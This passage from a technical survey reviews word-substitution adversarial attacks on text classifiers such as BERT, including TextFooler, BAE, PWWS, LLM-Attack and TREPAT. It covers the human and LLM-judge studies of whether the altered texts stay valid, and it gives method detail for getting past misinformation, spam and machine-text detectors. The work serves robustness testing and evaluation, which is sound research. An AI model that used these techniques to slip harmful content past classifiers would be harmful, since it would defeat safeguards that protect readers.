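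LanguageTool is much worse at detecting verb errors. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news items in which it had found no errors and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per item to an incorrect form. LanguageTool found only 0.97 errors per item. This weakness matters more when the word-vector threshold is high, because a high threshold favours other forms of the same word. For example, TFAdjusted changed "Chavez Recall Vote" to "Chavez Recall Voted" and "world oil market" to "world oil marketed".

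BERT-Attack caps the share of words it changes at 40%, which is eight words in an average MR review. A cap keeps the text recognisable, but a single swap can still reverse a review's meaning. For example, one attack changed "de broca has little enthusiasm" to "de broca has much enthusiasm".

A filter can score texts instead of simply accepting or rejecting them. Guo and colleagues check parts of speech first, then add up weighted scores for similarity, the number of changes, new grammar errors and perplexity, and use the total to guide the search. A good score on one measure can then offset a weak score on another.

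### Tightening the filters until people agree

Morris and colleagues asked people whether TextFooler and the genetic attack preserve meaning. Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the original and altered texts side by side with the differences highlighted. They rated their agreement with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Ten people rated each text, and there were 100 texts from successful attacks for each combination of attack and dataset.

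Morris and colleagues proposed an average rating of 4 ("agree") as the minimum acceptable. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. Part of the gap comes from the datasets, since only TextFooler's average includes MR and Yelp. But TextFooler also did better on IMDB alone, with 3.41. Morris and colleagues suggest that its sentence encoder helped.

The researchers then looked for similarity thresholds that people would accept. Raters first judged pairs of words without context, and the researchers used these ratings to set a minimum word similarity of 0.90. Next, they generated altered texts at five sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and had people rate 100 texts from each. At 0.98, raters agreed on average that the meaning was the same. TFAdjusted keeps TextFooler's search and combines these two thresholds with LanguageTool.

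| BERT as victim | IMDB | Yelp | MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning rating, TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 |
| Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Success rate, TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| Success rate, TFAdjusted | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| TFAdjusted without the word-vector filter | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% |
| TFAdjusted without the sentence filter | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
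| TFAdjusted without the grammar checker | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% |

The word-vector filter matters most by far. On IMDB, removing it raised the attack's success rate from 13.9% to 87.1%, even with the sentence filter still set at 0.98. The grammar checker removed hardly any successes that the other filters had not already removed.

The altered texts also became harder to spot. Raters saw a mix of original and altered MR reviews and had to pick out the ones a computer had changed. They were right 69.2% of the time for TextFooler and 58.8% for TFAdjusted, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

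The re-evaluation also reversed the ranking of the two attacks. Jin and colleagues had reported that TextFooler beat the genetic attack, but the two used different filters. With TextFooler's filters on MR, the genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of reviews and TextFooler's search on 91.1%. With the strict filters, the rates fell to 12.0% and 10.6%. TextFooler's apparent lead came from its looser filters, though its search needs far fewer queries. With TextFooler's filters, it used 77 queries per text, while the genetic search used 3,226.

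Some of TFAdjusted's successes may still be false, because an average rating above 4 does not make every altered text valid. The thresholds of 0.90 and 0.98 also reject good substitutions. Hauser and colleagues found that people accepted some substitutions that scored well below them.

### How many replacements are real synonyms

Chiang and Lee used WordNet to check 26,600 word replacements that PWWS had made in 4,140 news items. Only 20.2% were synonyms for the sense used in the text. Most of the rest matched a different sense of the original word, like "urge" for "recommend" in a film review, and 3.8% were other forms of the same word.

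They did the same for the top 30 unfiltered candidates from word vectors and from BERT, for words that TextFooler had replaced in AG News.

| Average number among 30 candidates | Word vectors | BERT, word masked | BERT, word visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms for the right sense | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Synonyms for another sense | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Antonyms | 0 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Other forms of the word | 1.55 | 0.57 | 1.19 |
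| Everything else | 27.22 | 28.93 | 27.99 |

For "private" in "Second Private Team", the word vectors offered "undercover", "soldier" and "camera". With the word masked, BERT offered "google", "facebook" and "ukrainian".

These figures make the candidates look worse than they are, because WordNet is a strict standard. It lists only one other synonym for "recommend" in the relevant sense, so even a perfect source could score at most 1 out of 30 for that word. The "everything else" row therefore mixes nonsense with acceptable near-synonyms, and Chiang and Lee did not have people separate the two.

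WordNet can also list synonyms that do not fit the words around them. "Commend" is a synonym for "recommend", but "I highly commend it" sounds odd. Chiang and Lee acknowledge this and treat a WordNet listing as a minimum requirement. Even that is too strict for many classification tasks, where substituting "pizza" for "pie" would keep the label. The counts show that attacks mostly do not substitute synonyms, but only people can judge how often this makes the altered text invalid.

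### What readers make of the altered texts

Hauser and colleagues asked people to rate single-word swaps from four attacks. For each attack, they showed 100 word pairs without context and another 100 inside an 11-word fragment. Ten people rated each pair from 1 to 7, where 5 meant "somewhat agree" that the change preserves the meaning. Context helped expose bad swaps from WordNet, which PWWS uses. The average rating for PWWS fell from 3.83 for words alone to 2.70 in context, while TextFooler's fell from 3.88 to 3.47.

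In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran a larger study of whole texts. They used nine attacks from TextAttack to alter film and business reviews of up to 50 words, and surveyed 378 people. Participants first saw altered and original reviews one at a time, labelled each positive or negative, and guessed whether a computer had altered it. They later compared other altered reviews with their originals and rated how well the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 to 4.

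The swap ratings in the table come from Hauser and colleagues, and the other columns come from Dyrmishi and colleagues.

| Attack | Swaps rated above 5 out of 7, in context | Reviews given the correct label | Reviews suspected of alteration | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts | | 88.8% | 21.4% | |
| TextFooler | 24% | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| PWWS | 13% | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
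| BERT-Attack | 7% | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| Particle swarm | | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 3% | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |

Both studies put TextFooler first, then PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE. Across all nine attacks, people gave the correct label to 71.9% of the altered reviews. For BAE and CLARE, they did little better than guessing between positive and negative, so a classifier counted as wrong on these texts has often made no mistake. Four attacks, including TextFooler and a faster version of the genetic attack, produced texts that people labelled about as accurately as the originals. All four take their candidate words from counter-fitted vectors.

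BAE's result is surprising because Garg and Ramakrishnan's annotators had labelled about 84% of its texts correctly. The recipe that Chiang and Lee describe has no word-vector filter, and the lack of a check for antonyms could explain part of the difference. When Hauser and colleagues added a minimum word similarity of 0.5 to BAE, its success rate on Yelp fell from 31.5% to 0.4%. BAE was still among the least suspicious attacks, probably because its replacements are fluent.

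Hauser and colleagues went on to estimate how many complete attacks were valid, counting an attack as valid only if every swap in it scored above some minimum. If p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words, and v is the share of swaps that reach the minimum, then

valid share ≈ p(1) × v + p(2) × v² + p(3) × v³ + …

With TextFooler's v of 0.24, an attack has a 24% chance of being valid if it changes one word, 6% if it changes two, and less than 0.1% if it changes five. Overall, about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks were valid, compared with slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. Hauser and colleagues concluded that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks are invalid.

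The formula treats the swaps in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues think this makes their estimate generous, because readers are less likely to accept a text with several changes even if each change is acceptable alone. The estimate could also err in the other direction, because good swaps would occur together in texts that contain mostly words with good synonyms.

Only 4% of TextFooler's successes are valid, yet people label 86% of its reviews correctly. These figures are compatible because the two studies measured different things. A review can lose much of its meaning and still be obviously negative. For testing a sentiment classifier, the label is what matters, and TextFooler does fairly well by that standard. Dyrmishi and colleagues also chose texts to cover small and large changes equally, so their percentages may differ from those of an ordinary attack run.

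Preserving meaning matters more when the label depends on exact facts. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes an attack that uses a masked language model to replace some words and deletes others. In a competition, human judges found that 7% of the attack's fact-checking texts kept their original meaning, 63% changed it, and 30% were nonsense. Almost all of these texts targeted a model that had already been made more robust through training, which probably forced the attack to make larger changes.

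People also notice grammar errors that software misses. Participants in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues reported new errors in 40.6% of altered reviews, while LanguageTool found errors in 17.7%. Changing more words made reviews less clear and more suspicious, but had no measurable effect on whether people gave the correct label. Capping the number of changes therefore helps keep the text natural more than it helps preserve the label.

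### Scoring validity with a language model

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to use large language models instead. In *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 rate, from 1 to 5, how well about 13,700 altered texts kept their meaning, and explain each rating. They then trained TinyLlama, a small model with 1.1 billion parameters, to do the same, and called the result AVLLM.

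A pilot study compared GPT-4 with people on five attacks:

| Attack | Reported success | Success that people judged valid | Success that GPT-4 judged valid | BERTScore (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 80.1% | 45.2% | 39.7% | 95.7 |
| PWWS | 87.6% | 29.0% | 29.1% | 94.7 |
| Genetic attack, faster version | 94.3% | 28.8% | 35.3% | 95.3 |
| TextFooler | 98.8% | 17.8% | 20.0% | 96.0 |
| BAE | 99.6% | 11.7% | 13.3% | 95.1 |

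GPT-4's totals are close to those of the human judges. BERTScore is useless here because it gives all five attacks nearly the same high score. Papers still rely on it, though the table shows that a high BERTScore is weak evidence that meaning was preserved. For example, *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), which tests attacks on automated peer review, describes most of its alterations as faithful in meaning because TextFooler and BERT-Attack had BERTScores above 0.98.

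AVLLM gave the same score as people on 86% of texts, and GPT-4 did so on 72%. Each was within one point of the human score on 99% of texts, but a one-point difference can still decide whether a text counts as valid. When Zhou and colleagues used TextFooler to attack BERT on MR, 93.9% of the attacks succeeded. The success rate fell to 50.3% when they required a score of at least 2, and to 16.0% when they required at least 3.

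Some judges are much less reliable. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid et al., 2025) used Llama-3-70B to check texts that an LLM had rewritten to fool a spam filter. Llama rated many of the rewritten messages as highly similar to the originals even though they were much shorter and kept only fragments of them. It also never gave a middle score of 3, 4 or 5. The paper recommends GPT-4o for this job. *SPARTA* (2025) treats the reliability of LLM scores as an open question and combines them with a cosine filter.

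A tester who uses an LLM judge should therefore check it against people on the same kind of text. *When Claims Evolve* (2025) gave three annotators 20 altered claims, half of which the LLM had accepted and half of which it had rejected. Including rejected texts is important because accepted texts alone can't show how many valid ones the judge throws away. Twenty claims are too few to estimate the judge's error rates, though, and all three annotators were authors of the paper.

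### How strict the filters should be

Strict filters make the remaining successful attacks more believable, but they also hide real weaknesses in the classifier. Zhou and colleagues compared filters on MR, averaging over four attacks and using GPT-4 to judge the results.

| Filter | Success rate | Success that GPT-4 judged valid | Seconds per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each attack's own | 86.2% | 25.6% | 2.9 |
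| Universal Sentence Encoder, at least 0.90 | 25.6% | 12.9% | 3.4 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder, at least 0.95 | 4.7% | 3.5% | 7.3 |
| AVLLM, at least 3 | 52.3% | 37.8% | 34.1 |
| AVLLM, at least 4 | 24.5% | 19.8% | 64.9 |

At 0.95, about three quarters of the encoder's successes were valid, but the attack found only a seventh as many valid texts as it did with its own filters. A tester who looked only at the 4.7% would think the classifier was much more robust than it is. AVLLM with a minimum of 3 found the most valid texts of any setting, but took about twelve times the computing time. Its lead may be somewhat inflated, because AVLLM was trained on GPT-4's ratings and GPT-4 was also the judge.

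How strict the filter should be also depends on the attacker. Natural prose may not matter to someone uploading a pirated document, or to a spammer whose readers still follow the link. In these cases, researchers who filter out clumsy text would underestimate the danger. By contrast, Dyrmishi and colleagues describe a hateful message that gets past the classifier but fails because readers no longer find it hateful. They advise researchers to describe the system and the attacker before choosing the criteria.

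A low success rate under strict filters does not mean the classifier is safe. TFAdjusted still fooled BERT on about one in seven of the IMDB reviews it attacked. In one MR review, changing "Skip the film" to "Skip the films" turned the prediction from negative to positive, though no reader would change the label. An attacker can try many texts and use the few that work. TFAdjusted also uses a greedy search, so a better search would find more successful attacks. Hauser and colleagues, who titled their paper *BERT is Robust!*, still consider a carefully analysed success rate of 10% to 20% with valid texts more valuable than one of 80% to 90% with nonsense.

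### The valid success rate

A tester can combine the two measurements in one number:

valid success rate = attack success rate × share of successes judged valid

Suppose a classifier has an accuracy of 90% and an attack succeeds on 80% of the texts the classifier got right. The usual after-attack accuracy is 90% × 0.20 = 18%. If people judge 30 of 100 sampled successes to be valid, the valid success rate is 80% × 0.30 = 24%, and the accuracy after valid attacks is 90% × 0.76, or about 68%.

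Discarding invalid texts only after the search can make an attack's success rate too low, because most attacks stop at their first success. If that text is invalid, the attack counts as a failure, though it might have found a valid text by continuing. When Zhou and colleagues used a score to discard TextFooler's invalid successes on MR after the search, 16.0% remained, but when they used the same score as a filter during the search, TextFooler succeeded on 58.0%. A tester should therefore put the best practical filter inside the attack and have people check the results.

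### Running a human check

The studies above suggest a practical procedure.

1. *Choose the question.* To check the label, show each text on its own, mixed with unaltered ones, and ask for the label. To check the meaning, show both versions with the changes highlighted and ask whether the changes preserve the meaning. Don't ask how similar the texts are. Morris and colleagues warn that people call two texts similar when they share most of their words, even if they mean different things. For the valid success rate of a classifier, the label question is usually the right one.
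2. *Choose and screen the raters.* They should read the language well and know what the labels mean. Include some pairs with obvious answers. Hauser and colleagues used "sofa" and "couch", which mean the same, and "good" and "bad", which don't. In their first trial many raters accepted "good" and "bad", apparently because both words fit the same sentences, so the researchers rewrote the instructions. No rater should label both versions of the same text.
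3. *Draw the sample.* Pick successful texts at random for each combination of attack, dataset and victim model, and don't remove the ugly ones. With 100 texts the margin of error is up to 10 percentage points either way, and with 400 it is up to 5. In the example above, 30 valid texts out of 100 give a valid success rate anywhere from about 17% to 31%.
4. *Measure agreement.* Use at least three raters per text and decide in advance how to settle ties. Report a measure that corrects for chance, such as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce. Judgements of meaning vary a lot. In the survey by Morris and colleagues, only about five of the ten raters, on average, chose the most common answer on the five-point scale.
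5. *Report the result for unaltered texts too.* People gave the dataset's label to only 88.8% of the original reviews in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues. TextFooler's 85.9% looks mediocre when compared with 100%, but it is less than three points below what the same people managed on ordinary reviews.

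## Asking a large language model for synonyms

Older sources of candidate words either don't use the sentence or often return words that differ in meaning from the original, so filters have to reject many candidates. An LLM can be given both the sentence and the word and asked for synonyms that fit.

*Red Teaming Language Model Detectors with Language Models* (May 2023) used word substitutions suggested by a large language model to fool detectors of machine-written text. The attack prompted ChatGPT for substitutes for several words at once. LLaMA, an early open model, was worse at following instructions, so each prompt had to cover only one word. In November, Wang and colleagues applied the idea to sentiment classifiers in LLM-Attack, which they compared with TextFooler and BAE under the same filters.

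### How LLM-Attack works

LLM-Attack ranks words by placeholder, using the token for unknown words. It keeps the top 40% of the words and works down the list.

For each of these words, the attack prompts ChatGLM-Pro, a Chinese LLM from 2023, for 15 synonyms that would preserve the meaning, syntax and grammar of the sentence. ChatGLM-Pro must return only a numbered list of words, starting with the one that would change the sentence least. Each prompt contains the word and the current version of the text, so later prompts should include earlier replacements. BERT-Attack, by contrast, bases all its predictions on the original text.

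Wang and colleagues tried several numbers of synonyms on 50 IMDB reviews and chose 15. They set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to 0 to keep the answers fairly stable.

The synonyms then have to pass these filters:

- The attack leaves stop words alone, changes no word twice and changes at most 40% of the text.
- The new word must be the same part of speech as the old one.
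- Pronouns stay, as do the names of people, places and companies, which a program called spaCy finds.
- The new word must be within a distance of 0.5 of the old one in a set of word vectors.
- A sentence encoder must give the two texts a similarity of at least 0.9.

The rule about names and pronouns is meant to prevent errors that Wang and colleagues found in BAE's output. BAE had changed the film title "Stupid Teenagers Must Die" to "Stupid Teenagers I Died" and "I love sci-fi" to "Me enjoys sci-fi". Wang and colleagues use the sentence encoder mainly to catch answers that contain more than a list of words, because they knew that encoders are poor at detecting antonyms and bad synonyms.

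The distance limit is ambiguous. It requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 if it is a squared distance, as in the genetic attack, but only 0.5 if it is 1 minus the cosine. Anyone repeating the test needs to know which definition applies, because the word-vector filter usually rejects more candidates than any other filter.

LLM-Attack takes its ranking, search and most of its filters from earlier attacks, so it is a fairly good test of its new source of candidate synonyms.

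### Results on BERT

Wang and colleagues attacked BERT on 500 texts from each of three datasets. They ran TextFooler and BAE twice, first with each attack's own filters and then with LLM-Attack's.

| Success rate | MR | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, own filters | 89.8% | 98.7% | 94.9% |
| TextFooler, LLM-Attack's filters | 31.4% | 76.0% | 66.2% |
| BAE, own filters | 59.2% | 67.5% | 58.8% |
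| BAE, LLM-Attack's filters | 16.2% | 36.4% | 21.4% |
| LLM-Attack | 25.5% | 53.7% | 42.3% |

Under the same filters, LLM-Attack performed better than BAE and worse than TextFooler on every dataset. One reason is that TextFooler chooses candidates that are close to the original word in a set of word vectors, so the distance filter removes few of them. LLM-Attack can use only synonyms that the LLM suggests and that are also close to the original word in those vectors. TextFooler also tries up to 50 candidates for each word, compared with 15 for LLM-Attack.

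Two people then judged successful texts from all three attacks, using the shared filters. The last column below shows a rough valid success rate, which is each attack's success rate on IMDB multiplied by its label agreement. The rate is rough because the agreement figures are not broken down by dataset.

| | Raters chose the correct label | Looked machine-altered | Valid success, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
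| Original texts | 90.2% | | |
| LLM-Attack | 89.1% | 13.0% | 48% |
| TextFooler | 78.3% | 56.5% | 60% |
| BAE | 77.2% | 39.1% | 28% |

The raters labelled LLM-Attack's texts almost as accurately as the originals and rarely suspected them. But TextFooler succeeded so much more often on IMDB that it still found more valid adversarial examples. The calculated rates of valid examples are 52% for TextFooler and 38% for LLM-Attack on Yelp, and 25% and 23% on MR. A tester who only needs the label to stay correct would therefore learn more from TextFooler with strict filters. LLM-Attack is better for simulating an attacker whose text has to look normal to a reader.

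The evidence for more natural text is also stronger than the evidence for more accurate labels. The percentages all fit 92 judgements per attack, which would mean two raters each judged 46 texts. The gap in label accuracy, between 89.1% and 78.3%, would then be only five texts, which could easily be chance. The gap in suspicion would be about 20 texts, too many to put down to chance.

GPT-4 also compared the altered texts. Like the human raters, it chose LLM-Attack's version more than half the time as the hardest to detect, the most grammatical and the easiest to understand.

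One example in the paper makes LLM-Attack look better than it is. The original review reads "you'll be rewarded with some fine acting". LLM-Attack changed "rewarded" to "advantaged", TextFooler changed it to "recompense", and BAE changed "fine" to "bad". Both raters preferred LLM-Attack's version, though few English speakers would write "advantaged with". TextFooler and BAE used their original, looser filters here because neither could fool BERT on this review under the strict ones.

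### How the word-vector filter can reject good synonyms

In the earlier example of "a tired script", TextFooler replaced "tired" with "weary", which loses the sense of recycled ideas. "Stale" and "hackneyed" would both be better.

WordNet groups "hackneyed" and "trite" with the sense of "tired" that means overused. An attack that pools synonyms from all senses, as PWWS does, can't limit these two to contexts where they fit. A prompt that contains the whole review shows that "tired" describes a script, so a capable LLM should return "stale" or "hackneyed" and leave out "weary".

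LLM-Attack's filter may then remove the synonyms that fit the sentence best. It compares each candidate with a single vector for "tired", without using the sentence, and that vector mostly reflects the word's most common meaning, needing rest. "Weary" is close to the vector, but "stale" may not be, even when it fits the sentence better. The filter can therefore undo the main advantage of including the sentence in the prompt.

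This could explain part of the gap between LLM-Attack and TextFooler, but the published figures can't show how much. To find out, a tester would count how many LLM-generated synonyms each filter rejects, switch off the word-vector filter, and have people label the extra successful attacks. If most of them are valid, the filter was causing the test to miss real weaknesses in the classifier. Switching it off should be less risky than it is for BAE, because LLM-Attack prompts its model for synonyms, while BAE has nothing else to remove antonyms.

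### LLM-generated synonyms and the older sources

Methods that don't use an LLM can also combine the sentence with the original word. In *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution*, Vladika, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2025) introduced ConCat, which gives RoBERTa the original sentence followed by the same sentence with the word masked. They had found that using only the masked sentence gave words that fit the context but drifted in meaning, while leaving the word visible mostly gave other forms of it or plain synonyms.

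ConCat improved on both, but it still produced antonyms and wrong word forms, so Vladika and colleagues added a WordNet check to remove them. In a survey, 21 of their colleagues chose ConCat's substitutes in 44% of answers, an older method's in 35%, and human annotators' in 33%. These figures add up to more than 100% because the methods sometimes gave the same word. ConCat runs on a small model and needs little compute, which makes it a better alternative to LLM-generated synonyms than BAE.

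An LLM can inflect a synonym to fit the sentence, returning "recycled" where WordNet would give "recycle", because the prompt shows where the word will go. It doesn't always get this right. *Stumbling Blocks* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) compares attacks on detectors of machine-written text, with synonyms from either WordNet or LLaMA. It leaves pronouns and prepositions unchanged to avoid grammatical errors, but warns that verbs could still end up in the wrong tense.

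Replacing one word can also make a neighbouring word wrong. If "overused" replaces "tired" in "a tired script", "a" has to become "an", and an attack that swaps only one word won't change it. LLM-Attack prompts the LLM for words that keep the grammar intact, so the LLM should avoid such candidates, but this also rules out some good synonyms.

If the prompt contains "primary school", an LLM is less likely than a dictionary to suggest "major" for "primary", because the context shows that the word is part of a fixed phrase. LLM-Attack still replaces one word at a time, and it protects names but not ordinary phrases. An LLM may also suggest a phrase to replace a single word, such as "worn out" for "tired". The attack must then either reject the phrase or count it as two words when calculating the perturbation rate.

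LLM-Attack needs one prompt for every word it tries to replace. An average IMDB review of 215 words can take up to 86 prompts, each containing the whole review. A run on 500 such reviews could take 43,000 prompts, compared with 4,000 for 500 MR reviews of 20 words. Real runs need fewer, because the attack skips stop words and names and stops at the first success. The older sources of synonyms take far less computation. Generating candidates doesn't count as querying the victim model, so comparing attacks only by queries would leave out most of the computation LLM-Attack needs.

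Anyone who downloads the same version of WordNet or the same counter-fitted vectors gets the same candidate synonyms. A hosted LLM may not give the same candidates later, because the company can change or withdraw it, and setting the temperature to 0 doesn't prevent that. Even with a fixed model, the candidates can depend on the wording of the prompt. A tester should therefore save the prompt, the model version, the date and every answer, so that others can rerun the attack from the saved answers.

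**Malformed output.** Unlike a dictionary, an LLM may add an explanation or refuse to answer. It can also repeat a word, return the original or write out the whole sentence. A sentence encoder is a poor way to catch these faults, especially in long texts, where a few stray words barely change the similarity score. It is safer for the program to check that each line contains one new word and to report how many answers failed.

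LLMs also tend to avoid crude or offensive words. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2025) reports that the models it used often replaced such language with euphemisms, which did not suit the style of the text and strayed from its meaning. This matters most for classifiers that detect abuse, because the attack needs to replace the words for which an LLM gives the worst synonyms.

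### One prompt per sentence or one reusable list

A tester can avoid most of the prompting by asking the LLM for synonyms of each word once, without giving it a sentence as context, and reusing the list for every text. If the texts contain 10,000 different words worth replacing, the list takes 10,000 prompts, however many texts and victim models the tester attacks. People can also check the list before the test begins.

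However, the list loses the context. The entry for "tired" would have to cover both tired people and tired scripts, so it would include both "weary" and "stale", and the attack would choose whichever did more damage to the classifier's prediction. The list might still be cleaner than the neighbours of a word vector, because the LLM would leave out words that are merely related. But it would bring back the wrong-sense errors that prompting with a sentence is meant to prevent. Separate entries for each sense would help only if the attack could reliably tell which sense a text uses.

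A third option is to generate the synonyms in context but in advance. The tester asks the language model for synonyms at every position in the original test texts that the attack may change, and saves the answers. The tester then uses the same candidates against every victim model. *Red Teaming Language Model Detectors with Language Models* asked ChatGPT about several words in one prompt, which reduces the number of prompts further.

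| | Prompt during the attack | Prompt for each text in advance | One list for all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the sentence | yes | yes | no |
| Takes earlier replacements into account | yes | no | no |
| Same candidates for every victim model | no | yes | yes |
| Works on new texts without more prompts | no | no | yes |
| Number of prompts grows with | words tried, in every run | words in the test set | size of the vocabulary |

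Generating the candidates for each text in advance works best for a benchmark that compares classifiers. If the attack prompts the language model as it runs, two classifiers can face different candidates for the same word because the earlier replacements differ. Prompting during the attack makes more sense for a developer who wants to find as many weaknesses as possible in a single classifier.

A fixed list is also useful for proving that a classifier is robust, because a proof has to cover a known set of substitutions. *CluCERT* (2025), which certifies the robustness of LLMs, uses WordNet and word vectors instead of LLM-generated replacements. It criticises an earlier method for relying on LLM output that nobody can verify and that may not fit the context. Using WordNet also avoids calling an LLM for every replacement. Saving and checking a list of LLM-generated synonyms would address much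 of this criticism.

### Ranking words with a language model

An LLM can also help choose which words to change. In *TF-Attack*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) ask ChatGPT to sort the words of a text into five levels by how much they affect the text's sentiment. This takes one prompt and no queries to the victim model. The attack then replaces words of the same level in parallel and tries more candidates for words in the higher levels. It otherwise follows BERT-Attack.

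The clearest test changed only the order of attack. The victim model was a version of LLaMA 2 trained to classify IMDB reviews.

| BERT-Attack with | Success rate | Words changed | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| its own importance scores | 84.2% | 9.9% | 0.78 |
| ChatGPT's five levels | 86.9% | 9.2% | 0.83 |
| random order | 75.3% | 18.4% | 0.47 |

ChatGPT's general knowledge of which words carry sentiment was at least as useful as measurements on the victim model. This may not hold for topic classification or misinformation detection, where a classifier can depend on words that no reader would pick out.

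TF-Attack saves more time when the victim model is slower. Against LLaMA, it took an average of 123 seconds per text, compared with 1,126 for BERT-Attack, which makes it about nine times faster. Against BERT, it took 14 seconds compared with 29, or about twice as fast. Both average speedups are lower than the "up to 20 times" in the paper's abstract.

The complete TF-Attack can add typos and meaningless handles as well as substitute words. In one film review, it changed "enamored" to "charmed", misspelled "creation" as "crekation" and added "@kjdjq2" at the end. These additions make its other results hard to interpret. For example, texts that BERT-Attack made to fool BERT also fooled other models 18% of the time on average, and TF-Attack raised this rate by 35 percentage points. Better ranking, the typos or both may have contributed to the increase.

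Li, Chen and colleagues also tried five wordings of the ranking prompt on 100 texts. The success rate ranged from 79.7% to 88.7% with ChatGPT and from 71.1% to 85.5% with Anthropic's Claude. Two versions of LLaMA 2 gave usable rankings in only three of ten trials, with success rates of 11% to 14%. When models are compared using a single prompt, an apparent difference between them can therefore come from the prompt's wording.

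### Replacing a few rare words

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *FDLLM*, use a much simpler attack, with no importance score or search. It removes stop words, picks the three or five rarest words that remain, and asks an LLM for a synonym of each that fits the text. The attack targets classifiers that identify which of 20 LLMs wrote a passage, partly from its rare words.

| Misattributed after three swaps | English | Chinese |
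|---|---|---|
| LM-D | 15.8% | 47.5% |
| OpenAI-D | 8.8% | 41.6% |
| FDLLM | 3.1% | 5.0% |

Changing five words instead of three made little difference. The rate for LM-D rose to 48.9% on Chinese texts and stayed at 15.8% on English texts. The similarity between original and altered texts was above 98% throughout, but this is a weak measure of synonym quality because three swaps barely change the vector of a whole passage.

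The attack uses few enough resources to be a useful first test. But it makes only one attempt at each text, without checking whether a different synonym would have worked, so its low success rates on FDLLM don't show that FDLLM would resist an attack that searched through several synonyms. Fu and colleagues also did not repeat the attack with WordNet, so the results don't show whether an LLM was needed.

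### Cutting rephrasings into small edits

Przybyła and colleagues ask an LLM to rephrase the text rather than to list synonyms. Their attack, TREPAT, then takes the rephrasing apart and uses only the pieces it needs:

1. It splits the text into sentences, and long sentences into shorter fragments.
2. An LLM rephrases each fragment, for instance in a more informal style.
3. An algorithm compares each rephrasing with the original and lists the differences as separate edits.
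4. The attack discards edits that only add or delete words, and any edit that would change more than two thirds of the fragment or a third of the text.
5. A beam search applies the remaining edits, keeping the five most damaging versions at each step, until the label changes. If the edits run out, the LLM rephrases the best version so far.

In one example, the original sentence was "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent." The LLM changed "rise of" to "surge in", "is resulting in" to "has caused", and "discontent" to "unease". The first two edits replace several words at once, which a single-word attack cannot do. It could change "rise" to "surge", but "surge of food prices" would sound odd.

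Przybyła and colleagues allowed only 50 queries per text, to imitate the limits on a social media account. However, the attack uses the classifier's probabilities, which an outsider would rarely see. The table shows the share of texts for which BERT's prediction changed.

| Task (average length) | BERT-Attack | BERT-Attack, random order | TREPAT | Whole rephrasings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda (24 words) | 34.6% | 34.6% | 38.7% | 56.3% |
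| Fact-checking (41 words) | 30.9% | 16.8% | 44.4% | 64.4% |
| Rumours (320 words) | 5.3% | 6.3% | 14.2% | 17.1% |
| Partisan news (709 words) | 0.0% | 11.0% | 18.5% | 30.0% |

BERT-Attack scored zero on partisan news because it uses one query per word to rank the words, so it reached the query limit before replacing any. Much of TREPAT's lead on long texts therefore comes from the low query limit. With 250 queries per text, BeamAttack, which takes its replacements from a masked language model, did better than TREPAT. Using whole rephrasings fooled BERT most often but changed the text much more. On the propaganda task, the automatic score for preserving meaning was 0.54 for whole rephrasings and 0.71 for TREPAT.

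Two linguists compared TREPAT's texts with those of the best rival, usually a version of BERT-Attack, for each task and victim model. When they had a preference, they judged TREPAT's text closer in meaning to the original in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task. They judged its language more natural in 52% to 59% of comparisons on three tasks, but in only 40% on fact-checking.

This advantage is smaller than LLM-Attack's. One likely reason is that TREPAT combines fragments of different rephrasings, which can produce repetitions such as "their sincerely-held belief beliefs". The LLMs also added information that was not in the original.

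The size of the LLM hardly mattered when Przybyła and colleagues tried six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. No model was best on every task, and the differences between them were small. The smallest came first on two of the four tasks. Small models may do well here because rephrasing a sentence is an easier instruction to follow than sorting every word into five levels.

Madrueño, Fernández-Isabel and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing text adversarial example generation using large language models*, combine several of these ideas. Their attack first prompts an LLM to paraphrase the text, then prompts it to replace the most important words with synonyms or misspellings, or to add neutral words beside them. On short and full-length reviews, it fooled the victim models 29% to 85% more than the best earlier method tested, while preserving meaning about equally well. This mixture of changes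 makes a strong attack, but the results don't separate out the effect of the synonyms.

### What attacks used in 2026

Papers from 2026 that needed synonyms mostly still got them from older sources. *RTD-Guard* used the two versions of TextFooler along with PWWS and BAE, and called all four attacks state of the art. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) used the LLM Qwen2.5 to paraphrase claims and make them informal, but took its synonyms from WordNet.

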